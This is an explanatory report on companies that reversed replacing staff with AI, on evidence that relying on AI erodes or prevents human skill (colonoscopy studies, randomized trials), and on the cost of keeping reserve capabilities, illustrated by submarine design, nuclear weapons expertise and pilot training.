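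Klarna had also never stopped using people. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said that all its customer service agents worked for outside suppliers and that the number it needed had fallen from about 3,000 to a little over 2,000. The chatbot had therefore taken over roughly a quarter of the work, and customers could still ask for a person. Customer Experience Dive reports instead that Klarna laid off agents who had institutional knowledge. Siemiatkowski's account is more specific. Klarna did lay off about 800 of its own employees in 2022, but that was before the chatbot, and he said none of them were customer service agents. If he is right, Klarna's suppliers still had many people answering its customers' questions every day.

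The chatbot's share of the work kept growing after the reversal:

| Date of report | Work done by the chatbot, in full-time agents |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 |
| May 2025 | 800 |
| November 2025 | 853 |

The May figure comes from *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, written by March (2025). In it, Siemiatkowski said that the chatbot would handle simple requests, such as checking a payment, and skilled people would handle the complicated ones. He also said that the outsourced agents had known little about the product and followed rigid templates. If so, Klarna had less human expertise to lose than the word "reversal" suggests, though he had an interest in playing down what the company had given up.

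The savings were modest. Klarna reported $39 million for 2024 in its filing for a stock market listing, according to The Information, and by November 2025 it was claiming $60 million. Its customer service and operations costs still rose from $42 million to $50 million in the third quarter, according to Customer Experience Dive, but active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth.

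By February 2026 Klarna was recruiting its own customers as part-time agents (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). Siemiatkowski called human help a "VIP experience" but still planned to cut headcount and outsourcing in the long run, according to Customer Experience Dive. In November 2026 the company began testing an AI assistant for shopping, returns and bookings (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*).

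Klarna's own workforce is a better place to look for lasting loss of skills. It fell from about 5,500 people in 2022 to below 3,000 in 2025, according to Computer Weekly. Layoffs in 2022 account for part of the drop, but Klarna also stopped hiring in late 2023 and used AI for much of the work of people who left. They left gradually and from many jobs, so the company could lose a skill without anyone deciding to give it up.

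### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the calls staff had to answer by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. It said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank reversed the decision within weeks of announcing it.

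On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. It admitted that it had not properly considered all the needs of the business and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 people could keep their jobs, move to other work in the bank or leave. The bank continued to pursue AI and announced a partnership with OpenAI the same month.

The bank did not have to regain the ability, because it still employed the people who knew the work. The union's challenge mattered because it forced the bank to check its figures while the staff were still there. Six months later, some of them would probably have found other jobs, and the bank would have had to train replacements.

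### What surveys of employers can show

Press coverage often treats such cases as a trend. *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (International Business Times UK, 2026) calls it the "AI boomerang" and cites Klarna and the carmaker Ford, which recruited experienced engineers. Ford can hire such engineers while other carmakers and suppliers still train them, but it would find this harder if the whole industry had cut the same jobs.

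The most quoted figure on regret comes from a survey commissioned in early 2025 by Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software. It covered just over 1,000 senior managers at medium-sized and large organizations in several countries. About 39% said their organization had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those, or about one in five of all the managers, said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies.

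Orgvue benefits when employers worry about planning their workforce badly. A wrong decision could also mean cutting the wrong people or too few. The survey is therefore weak evidence that half of AI layoffs were mistakes, and it does not show how many employers tried to rehire or whether they succeeded.

Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, surveyed 163 customer service leaders in March 2025, and 95% planned to keep human agents. Gartner also predicted that by 2027 half of the organizations expecting to cut their customer service staff sharply would abandon those plans. Abandoning such a plan would not be a reversal, because the staff would never have left.

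Ivanova's article on Klarna also cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, who said that only one in four AI projects had delivered the return they expected. The survey did not cover layoffs, and a disappointing project may never have replaced anybody, so the results can't show how often companies need to take work back.

### Does human ability return when the system goes?

Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organizations wrongly assume an AI system's effects end when they switch it off. Frimpong calls what remains "AI debris", which includes distorted records, routines designed around the system and harm that nobody has put right. One of its six kinds is "capability debris", the loss of human judgment and expertise. Frimpong writes that "the absence of the system does not restore the human capacity it displaced", and suggests asking whether staff could do the original task competently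 today without the system.

In 2024, McDonald's ended a three-year trial of AI order-taking at its drive-throughs. The system had made mistakes such as adding bacon to an ice cream order. The trial involved only about 100 of the company's more than 13,000 American restaurants, so nearly all its staff had kept taking orders themselves.

| Case | How long the system had done the work | Who still did the work by hand | Could people do it at the reversal? |
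|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish accounting firm | 7 years, or more than 10 | Almost nobody | No, but improving two years later |
| McDonald's | 3 years, at about 100 restaurants | Staff at the other restaurants | Almost certainly |
| Klarna | 15 months, for about a quarter of the work | More than 2,000 outsourced agents | Yes |
| Commonwealth Bank | Weeks | The 45 staff and their colleagues | Yes |

Only the accounting firm clearly supports Frimpong's claim, but the other three cases do not contradict it. Klarna, McDonald's and Commonwealth Bank had no trouble taking work back because people had kept doing it, so the companies had lost little capacity. They also reversed early or had handed over only part of the work, and a newcomer can learn the tasks involved fairly quickly. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of time, the share of work handed over and the difficulty of the task.

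Frimpong's evidence does not settle the question. The paper cites the accounting case for its claim about deskilling, so it adds no independent support for that claim. Its main examples are a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after finding it was biased against women, and a Dutch system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has documented how Amazon's recruiters worked afterward. An official inquiry found that the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and many were still waiting for compensation after the system was gone. This is strong evidence that a system's harm can outlast it, but it concerns the families and the government's reputation more than officials' skills.

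The paper proposes a checklist for withdrawing AI systems, which includes interviewing staff, assessing gaps in their training and reviewing the quality of their decisions. Frimpong concedes that organizations have little reason to document their own failures, and expects the checklist to work only if regulators or large customers demand it. The checklist would also have come late for AccComp, whose accountants lost their skills while the program was working well. By the time the firm dropped the program, interviews might not have revealed the problem, since the staff did not know which steps they were missing. A more reliable check would have been to have the accountants handle a few real clients without the program and compare their results with the program's.

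## What happens to people's skills when AI does the work

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem that the Finnish accountants later had. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* was about people who run automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But while the machine runs well, the operator gets no practice at the work. Taking over is also harder than ordinary work, because machines usually fail when something unusual has happened.

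Bainbridge thought that both manual and mental skills would suffer. Operators who have lost their feel for the controls tend to overcorrect, so the process swings back and forth. Those who no longer make decisions recall what they know more slowly, because people recall best what they use often. Watching the machine helps little, since even a motivated person can't concentrate on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.

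She also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time on each shift, or practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators step in so rarely.

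Bainbridge argued from existing knowledge in psychology and engineering, and did not measure how fast operators lose their skills. Some of the first measurements of how AI affects people's skills come from hospitals, which routinely record how well doctors do one task.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's skill is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

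Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors found adenomas in 145 of the later patients, compared with about 184 at the old rate. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could have been slight or more than a third of the original rate.

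All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and only four of them had a higher rate afterward. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening program on 1 January 2022, the centers used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Later patients were also slightly younger and more often male, though adjusting for age and sex made little difference. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the searching. Doctors may have searched faster because they were busier.

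The examinations with AI give another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. After the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Doctors who had become less careful might do worse even with the software on, but a change in patients or workload could explain the same drop. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarizes the published objections, describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the figures imply only about 49 advanced adenomas before and 41 after, too few to reveal a modest decline.

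Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like but paid less attention, and they might recover quickly.

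*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. It followed one Japanese center from January 2021 to December 2023. The center installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it. Fifty-three doctors performed them, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). When working without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

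The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this robust evidence that long-term use does not erode skill. It acknowledged that the study covered one center, left out beginners and had developers of the software on its team. The doctors' three additional years of experience could also have hidden a small loss of skill. Doctors in both this study and the Polish one kept doing examinations without AI, so neither study shows what would happen if they stopped.

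The detection rate may also be an imperfect measure of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The patients in the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. But if the letter is right, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while the more important ability to find dangerous growths declined.

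### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomized experiments avoid the main problem of the Polish study because they assign access to the AI at random. But most last less than an hour and test online volunteers or students on small tasks.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials, which involved 1,222 people in sessions of 13 to 15 minutes. The researchers randomly gave some participants a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the solution to every problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then they removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the reading comprehension trial, people who had used AI solved 76% of these problems, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone.

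The two trials with fractions show how much the method of excluding participants matters. In the first, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but participants with AI could pass that test by copying. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took first without AI. The AI group then solved 71% and the control group 77%, and this 6-point gap is a better estimate than the 17-point gap in the first trial.

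People are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, and part of the gap reflects effort, because the AI groups skipped more problems. In the reading trial they skipped 8% and the control group skipped 1%, which could account for up to about half of the gap. Participants were paid the same whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to keep trying on hard problems. A professional responsible for the result would probably try harder.

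Scores also varied with how people said they had used the AI. In the second fractions trial, the 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, well above the control group. This suggests that stronger or keener people chose to do without it, so these differences do not show the effect of how people used it.

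Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) examined that choice more closely in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, using logic puzzles in which people put six objects in order. The 124 participants solved puzzles alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could request help, then alone again. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a group that could not get help or to groups that lost 0.1 or 0.18 of a point per request. Each request revealed the correct position of one object. Of the 82 participants who could request help, 33 never did.

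In the final period the three groups were equally accurate, but the group with cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group with no help. People who had asked for help improved less than those who had not, and those who spent more of their time thinking before asking improved more. These last two findings are correlations, because the researchers did not assign anyone to ask or to think. They did randomize the price of help, but that shows only that cheap help left people slower.

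Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a task closer to professional work. They asked 52 software developers to complete a task using a programming library they did not know, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI users scored 17% lower on a later test without AI and did not finish the task significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they too had chosen how to use it, so delegating may not have caused their lower scores. The experiment covered one short period of learning, so it does not show how well the developers would know the library after months of use.

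Some trials had more people or a longer delay before the test. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them:

| Trial | People | Help from AI | Test without AI | Result compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, school mathematics | About 1,000 | Chatbot that gave answers | Later exam | 17% lower |
| The same trial | Same students | Chatbot that gave hints | Later exam | No detectable difference |
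| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Assistant used freely | At first and after one week | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mostly still there after a week |
| Barcaui | 120 | Chatbot used freely | Surprise test after 45 days | 11 percentage points lower |

The school trial is the most useful of these, because the researchers randomized the kind of help as well as access to it. Students whose chatbot gave answers did 48% better on practice problems but worse in the exam, so the loss didn't show in their practice scores. Students whose chatbot gave hints improved even more in practice and had no detectable loss in the exam. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains came mostly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

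Not every short trial finds harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked on a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Using AI did not hurt anyone's results, and it modestly helped people with less education. Because the questions came immediately and concerned the same problem, the researchers describe this as carried-over performance rather than learning.

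### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Most of these experiments are closer to never-skilling, though people often cite them as evidence of deskilling. The school students were learning mathematics for the first time. Shen and Tamkin's developers could already program but were beginners with that library. Fan notes that the same person can be using a well-formed skill in one field while still acquiring one in another. The study of Polish doctors, who had decades of practice, is a better test of deskilling.

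The remedies differ because only a deskilled person has an old skill to recover. Someone who once did the work well needs regular practice without the machine, and perhaps a refresher course. They remember what good work looks like, so they can notice some of their own mistakes. Someone who never learned the work needs full training, with cases that get harder and a teacher who corrects them, because a few days of unaided practice would mostly let them repeat their errors.

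Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a study that estimated that a trainee needs experience of 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women for adequate detection. A hospital could give experienced doctors who have become careless a few weeks of work without AI, but younger doctors who had never learned to search the bowel themselves would each need hundreds of supervised training examinations. If the hospital waited until its older doctors had retired, it would have to find teachers elsewhere.

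Never-skilling is also harder to detect than deskilling. An employer can test for deskilling by comparing people's unaided work with their own earlier results, but beginners have no earlier results, and their assisted work is a poor substitute. When Wu and colleagues used people's scores while help was available to predict their final scores, they overestimated the final scores of those who had used the help. The fairest comparison is with beginners who trained without AI, but they become scarce once everyone uses it.

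Medical educators also describe mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that passes for a real one. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than diagnoses made without an explanation. The students' confidence also stopped matching how often they were right. Before reteaching the skill, a teacher would have to find the error and persuade such students that they were wrong.

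AI can also provide some of the missing training. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practiced responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and gave advice. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. The participants still got practice because they did the work themselves.

### How quickly people relearn

Relearning is usually faster than first learning. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this on himself in 1885. He memorized lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and timed how long he needed to learn them again. Relearning took about a third less time than the original learning after a day, and about a fifth less after a month, even when he could no longer recite the list.

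Physical skills last much longer than lists of syllables. In 1962 Edwin Fleishman and James Parker reported that people who learned to control a simulated aircraft on a radar interception, then stopped practicing for up to two years, lost little of the skill and regained most of what they had lost within minutes. Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined dozens of studies in 1998 and found that, after more than a year without practice, the average person scored 1.4 standard deviations lower than at the end of training, which is worse than about 92% of people had done when the training ended. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

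Airline pilots show the same difference. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. Most could still scan the instruments and fly by hand, although they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. AI mostly takes over mental work, so the pilots' navigation is probably a better guide to its effects than their handling of the controls.

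*The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates these differences by fitting one model of forgetting to data from four fields. The estimated rates differ by a factor of about 25, with flying fading slowest and exam knowledge fastest. The ranking is plausible, but the data are weak. The paper treats flying as a physical skill, yet its figure for pilots comes from tests of situational awareness. It also attributes the whole Polish decline to forgetting, although the doctors had kept practicing.

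How well refresher training works depends heavily on how often people get it. In a 2019 trial, Rebecca Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned health care workers to practice cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practiced monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practiced every three months and 15% of those who practiced once a year. CPR is a short physical routine, so the right interval for reading scans or checking accounts could be quite different.

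Practice also has to resemble the real situation. In another simulator study, Casner and colleagues (2013) found that airline pilots handled emergencies well when these came up as they did in regular training, but responded more slowly and less reliably when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Employees may likewise be better at catching AI mistakes in a scheduled test than during ordinary work.

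### After the AI has gone

Very few studies of AI follow people after they go back to working without it. The closest is the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory test.

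| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors, and after it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The less experienced doctors' apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, almost disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, because those with higher rates did most of the examinations in the last phase. The trial could have missed a modest change, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in that phase, one of them only 14.

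Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The figures for experienced doctors are consistent with that idea. The Norwegian trial's confidence interval allows for a drop of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, less than the 31% drop that the Polish researchers estimated for adenomas. But the measures differ, the Polish estimate is uncertain, and the Norwegian trial did not test doctors without AI during the phase in which they used it. The trial therefore can't show whether they lost any skill during that phase or, if they did, how fast they regained it.

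Other studies of AI provide even less evidence about recovery. The tests after one week and after 45 days measured what people had retained, not how they improved once they practiced again. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people checked claims with AI over several weeks. They did better with AI, but their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined from week to week. Without a control group, the researchers could not tell whether AI caused the decline. The participants were also using AI regularly, so the study did not test whether their skills recovered after they stopped.

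Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and university staff over six months, with 21 to 36 people in each round. They had no control group and say six months was too short to show whether any loss of skill reverses. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that existing evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

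A direct test would measure people's unaided work, give some of them AI for long enough to cause a loss, take it away, and then track how many weeks of practice they needed to return to their old level. None of these studies did all of that. People in them also handed over their work for a much shorter time, or less completely, than the Finnish accounting firm did.

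## What it costs to keep a capability in reserve

Nobody has measured how long people need to recover from relying on AI, so an organization that may have to work without it could keep some people in practice. Governments and companies have done this with other kinds of work, maintaining a reserve capability at small scale in case they need it again. Reserves are easy to cut because they cost money every year but are useful only if the need arises.

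### A rule for deciding

A reserve is worth paying for when its yearly cost is below the yearly chance of needing the capability times the rebuilding cost that the reserve avoids:

c < p × R

Here c is the yearly cost, p is the chance of needing the capability in any one year, and R is the cost avoided. Suppose a company buys a part it used to make and estimates a 5% chance each year that its supplier will fail. Rebuilding production from nothing would cost $65 million, including the sales lost in the meantime, while expanding a small reserve line would cost $5 million. The reserve would avoid $60 million in costs, so the company should pay up to 5% of that, or $3 million, a year to keep it. On average the need arises after 20 years, by which time payments of $3 million a year add up to $60 million.

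The rule assumes that the reserve will work. If the company thinks the chance of that is only two in three, the most it should pay falls to $2 million a year. It can't know the odds without testing the reserve from time to time.

The calculation changes when the organization knows roughly when it will need the capability. A shipyard that expects to design a new submarine in seven years should compare the cost of keeping its design team until then with the cost of rebuilding it.

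The next table shows the most an organization should pay each year, in millions of dollars, for different estimates of the two numbers.

| Yearly chance of needing the capability | $30 million avoided | $60 million avoided | $120 million avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The largest answer is 20 times the smallest, and sensible people could disagree by that much about a real case. Organizations rarely need a lost capability back, and the reasons differ each time, so they have few past cases to help them estimate how likely they are to need one. Delegating the work can also make that more likely, because a supplier can charge more when its customers have no alternative.

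The cost of rebuilding, which a reserve avoids, is no easier to estimate. It depends on how fast people forget, whether anyone who still has the ability will help, and whether the work depends on something nobody knows about, like the impurity in Fogbank. The figures also often come from people with a stake in them. Staff whose jobs depend on the reserve have reason to overstate the cost of rebuilding, and managers looking for savings have reason to understate it.

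### The value of waiting

The rule also leaves out the value of keeping a choice open when a loss can't be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point about environmental damage in 1974. Suppose the reserve costs $4 million a year instead of $3 million, so that under the rule the company should close it. But the company thinks the yearly chance of needing it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and expects to find out which within a year. If it closes the reserve now, it can't reopen it even if the chance turns out to be 9%.

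Waiting a year costs the company $1 million on average, because it pays $4 million for protection worth $3 million. If the chance turns out to be 1%, the company closes the reserve. If the chance is 9%, the reserve is worth $5.4 million a year, and the company gains $1.4 million a year by keeping it, for an average of about 11 years. The prospect of that gain is worth about $7 million today, so the company should wait.

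This argument justifies keeping a capability only if the organization will learn something useful by waiting and would find the closure hard to reverse. A company that could hire the same people back next year has little reason to pay them in the meantime.

### Paying to keep American submarine designers

In the 1990s, RAND's *The U.S. Submarine Production Base* examined whether the Navy should stop building submarines after the Cold War and start again later. After a long gap, the first new boat would have taken nine years to build instead of six while the yard rebuilt its workforce. Shutting down production, maintaining the facilities and restarting would have cost about $2.75 billion, or about $1.5 billion if the yard could keep 1,000 workers busy with overhauls.

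Postponing construction would also have saved money, mainly by pushing large payments into the future. Over all costs through 2030, the longest possible gap would have saved less than $1 billion compared with the shortest, a difference within the margin of error. RAND recommended building soon because a restart could go badly wrong. The Navy began buying Virginia-class submarines in fiscal year 1998, so the actual cost of a restart is unknown.

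By 2007 the Navy had no new submarine design under way for the first time since the arrival of nuclear power. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, compared keeping more designers than current work required with letting the design workforce shrink and rebuilding it later. They assumed the next design would start in 2014 and take 15 years.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
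|---|---|---|
| Designers and engineers to keep during the gap | 800 | 1,050 |
| Saving compared with letting the workforce shrink | About 10% | 36% |
| Further saving from starting early and taking 20 years | 17% | 22% |

Under other assumptions about the workload and start date, the estimated saving from keeping designers ranged from nothing to 46%. The two yards supplied the data on productivity, hiring and training and would have received the money, so the estimates may be biased toward keeping people on.

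The reserve designers would also have needed something to design. They could have updated the Virginia class or designed submarines that nobody intended to build, but RAND doubted that this would maintain their skills as well as a real project would. It therefore preferred to start the next design by 2009 and spread the work over 20 years. But with that schedule, some of the technology could be out of date by the time the first boat went to sea, and the Navy would have more time to change its mind about what it wanted.

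The Navy also needed its own designers. Its Carderock center designs parts that private companies can't or won't, such as propulsion units, and runs large test facilities. Carderock's experts estimated that a full submarine design would need 349 people there and that a core of 170 would be enough to rebuild from. At about $323,000 a year per person, that core would cost $55 million a year. Existing work would pay for about $23 million, leaving a gap of $30 million to $35 million. Some specialties had only a few people in the core, such as four for overall ship design and one for alternative power sources, so a few resignations could have left them with no one.

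Over the seven years to 2014, the Carderock reserve would have cost $210 million to $245 million. RAND did not estimate the cost of rebuilding the group, so the rule can't show whether the reserve was worth that much. But the reserve would have cost little compared with designing a submarine. In fiscal year 2010 alone, the Navy spent about $497 million developing what became the Columbia-class missile submarine.

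That spending shows the Navy started before 2014, much as RAND had advised. A real project therefore tested the designers' skills, and the yards are now building what they designed. Labs (2026) told Congress that by early 2024 the first Columbia was 12 to 16 months late and Virginia-class boats were 24 to 36 months late. The Virginia is a much older design, so problems in the yards and among suppliers probably explain more of the delays than a loss of design skill does.

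The Navy has since allowed another gap to open, because a tight budget led it to delay buying the first SSN(X) attack submarine from fiscal year 2035 to 2040. Congressional Research Service's *Navy Next-Generation Attack Submarine (SSN[X]) Program* (2025) quotes the Navy calling the delay "a significant challenge" for the companies that design submarines. The Navy still requested $622.8 million for SSN(X) research and development in fiscal year 2026, so some designers have real work. It also plans to buy ten more Virginias between 2027 and 2031, partly to preserve the production base, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy goes All In on Submarines in Released Shipbuilding Plan*. Those orders will keep welders in practice but will do much less for people who design new submarines.

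Navy officials who judge designs face a similar problem. The headquarters staff for ship design had fallen to 20% of its Cold War level by the mid-2000s, although many of the jobs had moved to centers such as Carderock. RAND expected the remaining jobs to survive a design gap but thought the staff would get worse at judging how a whole submarine fits together, so staff numbers alone may not show whether the Navy has kept its oversight expertise.

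### Britain's steady sequence of orders

Britain asked similar questions while the Astute program was in trouble. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base*, estimated that Britain needed about 200 professionals working continuously on submarine design to keep the capability. Updating the Astute, sketching future submarines and designing unmanned underwater vehicles would not, even together, give them enough work of the right kind.

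The alternative was what the study called a "drumbeat", a fixed interval between submarines. The study also worked out when the old missile submarines should retire. Retiring them at 25 years old would leave the designers with a gap of about six years in their work after they designed the replacements. If the submarines retired at 40, the gap would come sooner and last longer. Retiring them at 30 to 35 would keep the designers busiest.

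The plan in 2005 was to deliver the second and third Astutes at 18-month intervals. The navy commissioned five more boats in the 15 years after the first entered service in August 2010, or one every three years. A defense review in 2010 had delayed the new missile submarines, and the ministry slowed the remaining Astutes partly so that the yard would not run out of work. Orders continued despite a budget cut, but at about half the planned speed, and each boat had to cover more of the yard's fixed costs.

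Britain kept enough design skill to develop two further classes of submarine. In 2025 the government announced plans for up to 12 SSN-AUKUS attack submarines, one every 18 months. The yard has not yet shown it can keep up that pace.

### Weapons knowledge without nuclear tests

American weapons designers lost their main form of practice when nuclear testing stopped in 1992. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013) reports that the United States had used an average of six test explosions to develop each new weapon. After testing stopped, Congress paid for large research machines, partly so that scientists could still return to weapons design. One, a giant laser at Livermore, cost about $3.5 billion, though it also serves other research.

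Buffett, an Air Force officer, judged that Livermore's working environment and data management system did too little to pass on tacit knowledge. Earlier, younger scientists had learned by working beside experienced ones on one new weapon after another. The civilian nuclear power industry had begun to organize to prevent the same loss in 2004, through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Buffett's paper is one outsider's assessment, but the laboratories have since started programs that address the same weakness.

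Los Alamos started its preservation work late. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) recounts that when the Rocky Flats plutonium plant closed in 1989, its production records went into boxes in a Denver vault and were "nearly forgotten". The laboratory opened its present archive center in 2019. A new AI search tool covers more than two million documents, which would have taken human cataloguers about 2,000 years to index. Another team has recorded more than 100 videos of experts over the past eight years. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, said that in his day knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone" (Los Alamos National Laboratory).

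Training takes much more time than archiving. In a three-year course at Los Alamos, 10 to 15 scientists spend up to 20 hours a week learning weapons design. With 15 students at 20 hours each, the laboratory gives up the equivalent of seven or eight full-time staff. New weapons physicists need five to ten years to become fully productive. Los Alamos estimates that a new online package for staff on the W93, a warhead now in development, saves each of them 55 hours of searching for information, or about a week and a half of work. Better access to records can therefore shorten training only slightly.

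The laboratories have had some chances to test these skills. In 2025 they and the weapons plants finished updating the W88 submarine warhead, and much of approving old parts for reuse was new to Los Alamos. The W93 should be a harder test because the laboratory has to develop a new warhead. Neither program includes a nuclear explosion, so the designers cannot check their judgment the way their predecessors could. The scientific workforce survived the end of nuclear testing because Congress kept paying for it, but the effort to record what retiring experts knew came too late for many of them.

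### Navigating by the stars and flying by hand

Some skills cost far less to keep. Navigators can find a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the height of the sun or stars above the horizon, a method called celestial navigation. In 1998 the US Naval Academy announced that it was dropping its course in this method because satellite positioning was easier and more accurate. It brought the subject back in the 2015–16 academic year, when officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals.

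The return was easy because the method is in textbooks and other people still practiced it. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its graduates needed it for their Coast Guard licenses. The licensing rule in effect kept the skill available to the Navy for free.

But only part of the skill has come back. A few hours of lessons can teach the principle of celestial navigation, but taking accurate sights from a moving deck requires regular practice. Lessons alone are therefore weak evidence that crews could navigate this way for weeks in a war.

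Airline pilots can practice more cheaply by switching off the autopilot on an ordinary flight in good weather. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued voluntary guidance urging airlines to encourage this after an analysis found an increase in manual flying errors. Three years later the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, so the agency could not tell whether the guidance was working.

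Simulator training has firmer rules. Since March 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots to recover from stalls and to fly by hand in certain difficult conditions. Instructors can see whether a pilot has these skills, which makes this the best tested of the reserves described here. But Casner's research showed that simulator tests can miss how pilots react when an emergency surprises them.

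The pandemic also showed how much pilots depend on routine flights for practice. Airlines grounded much of their fleets in 2020, and the FAA temporarily let pilots go longer than the usual 90 days without three takeoffs and landings.

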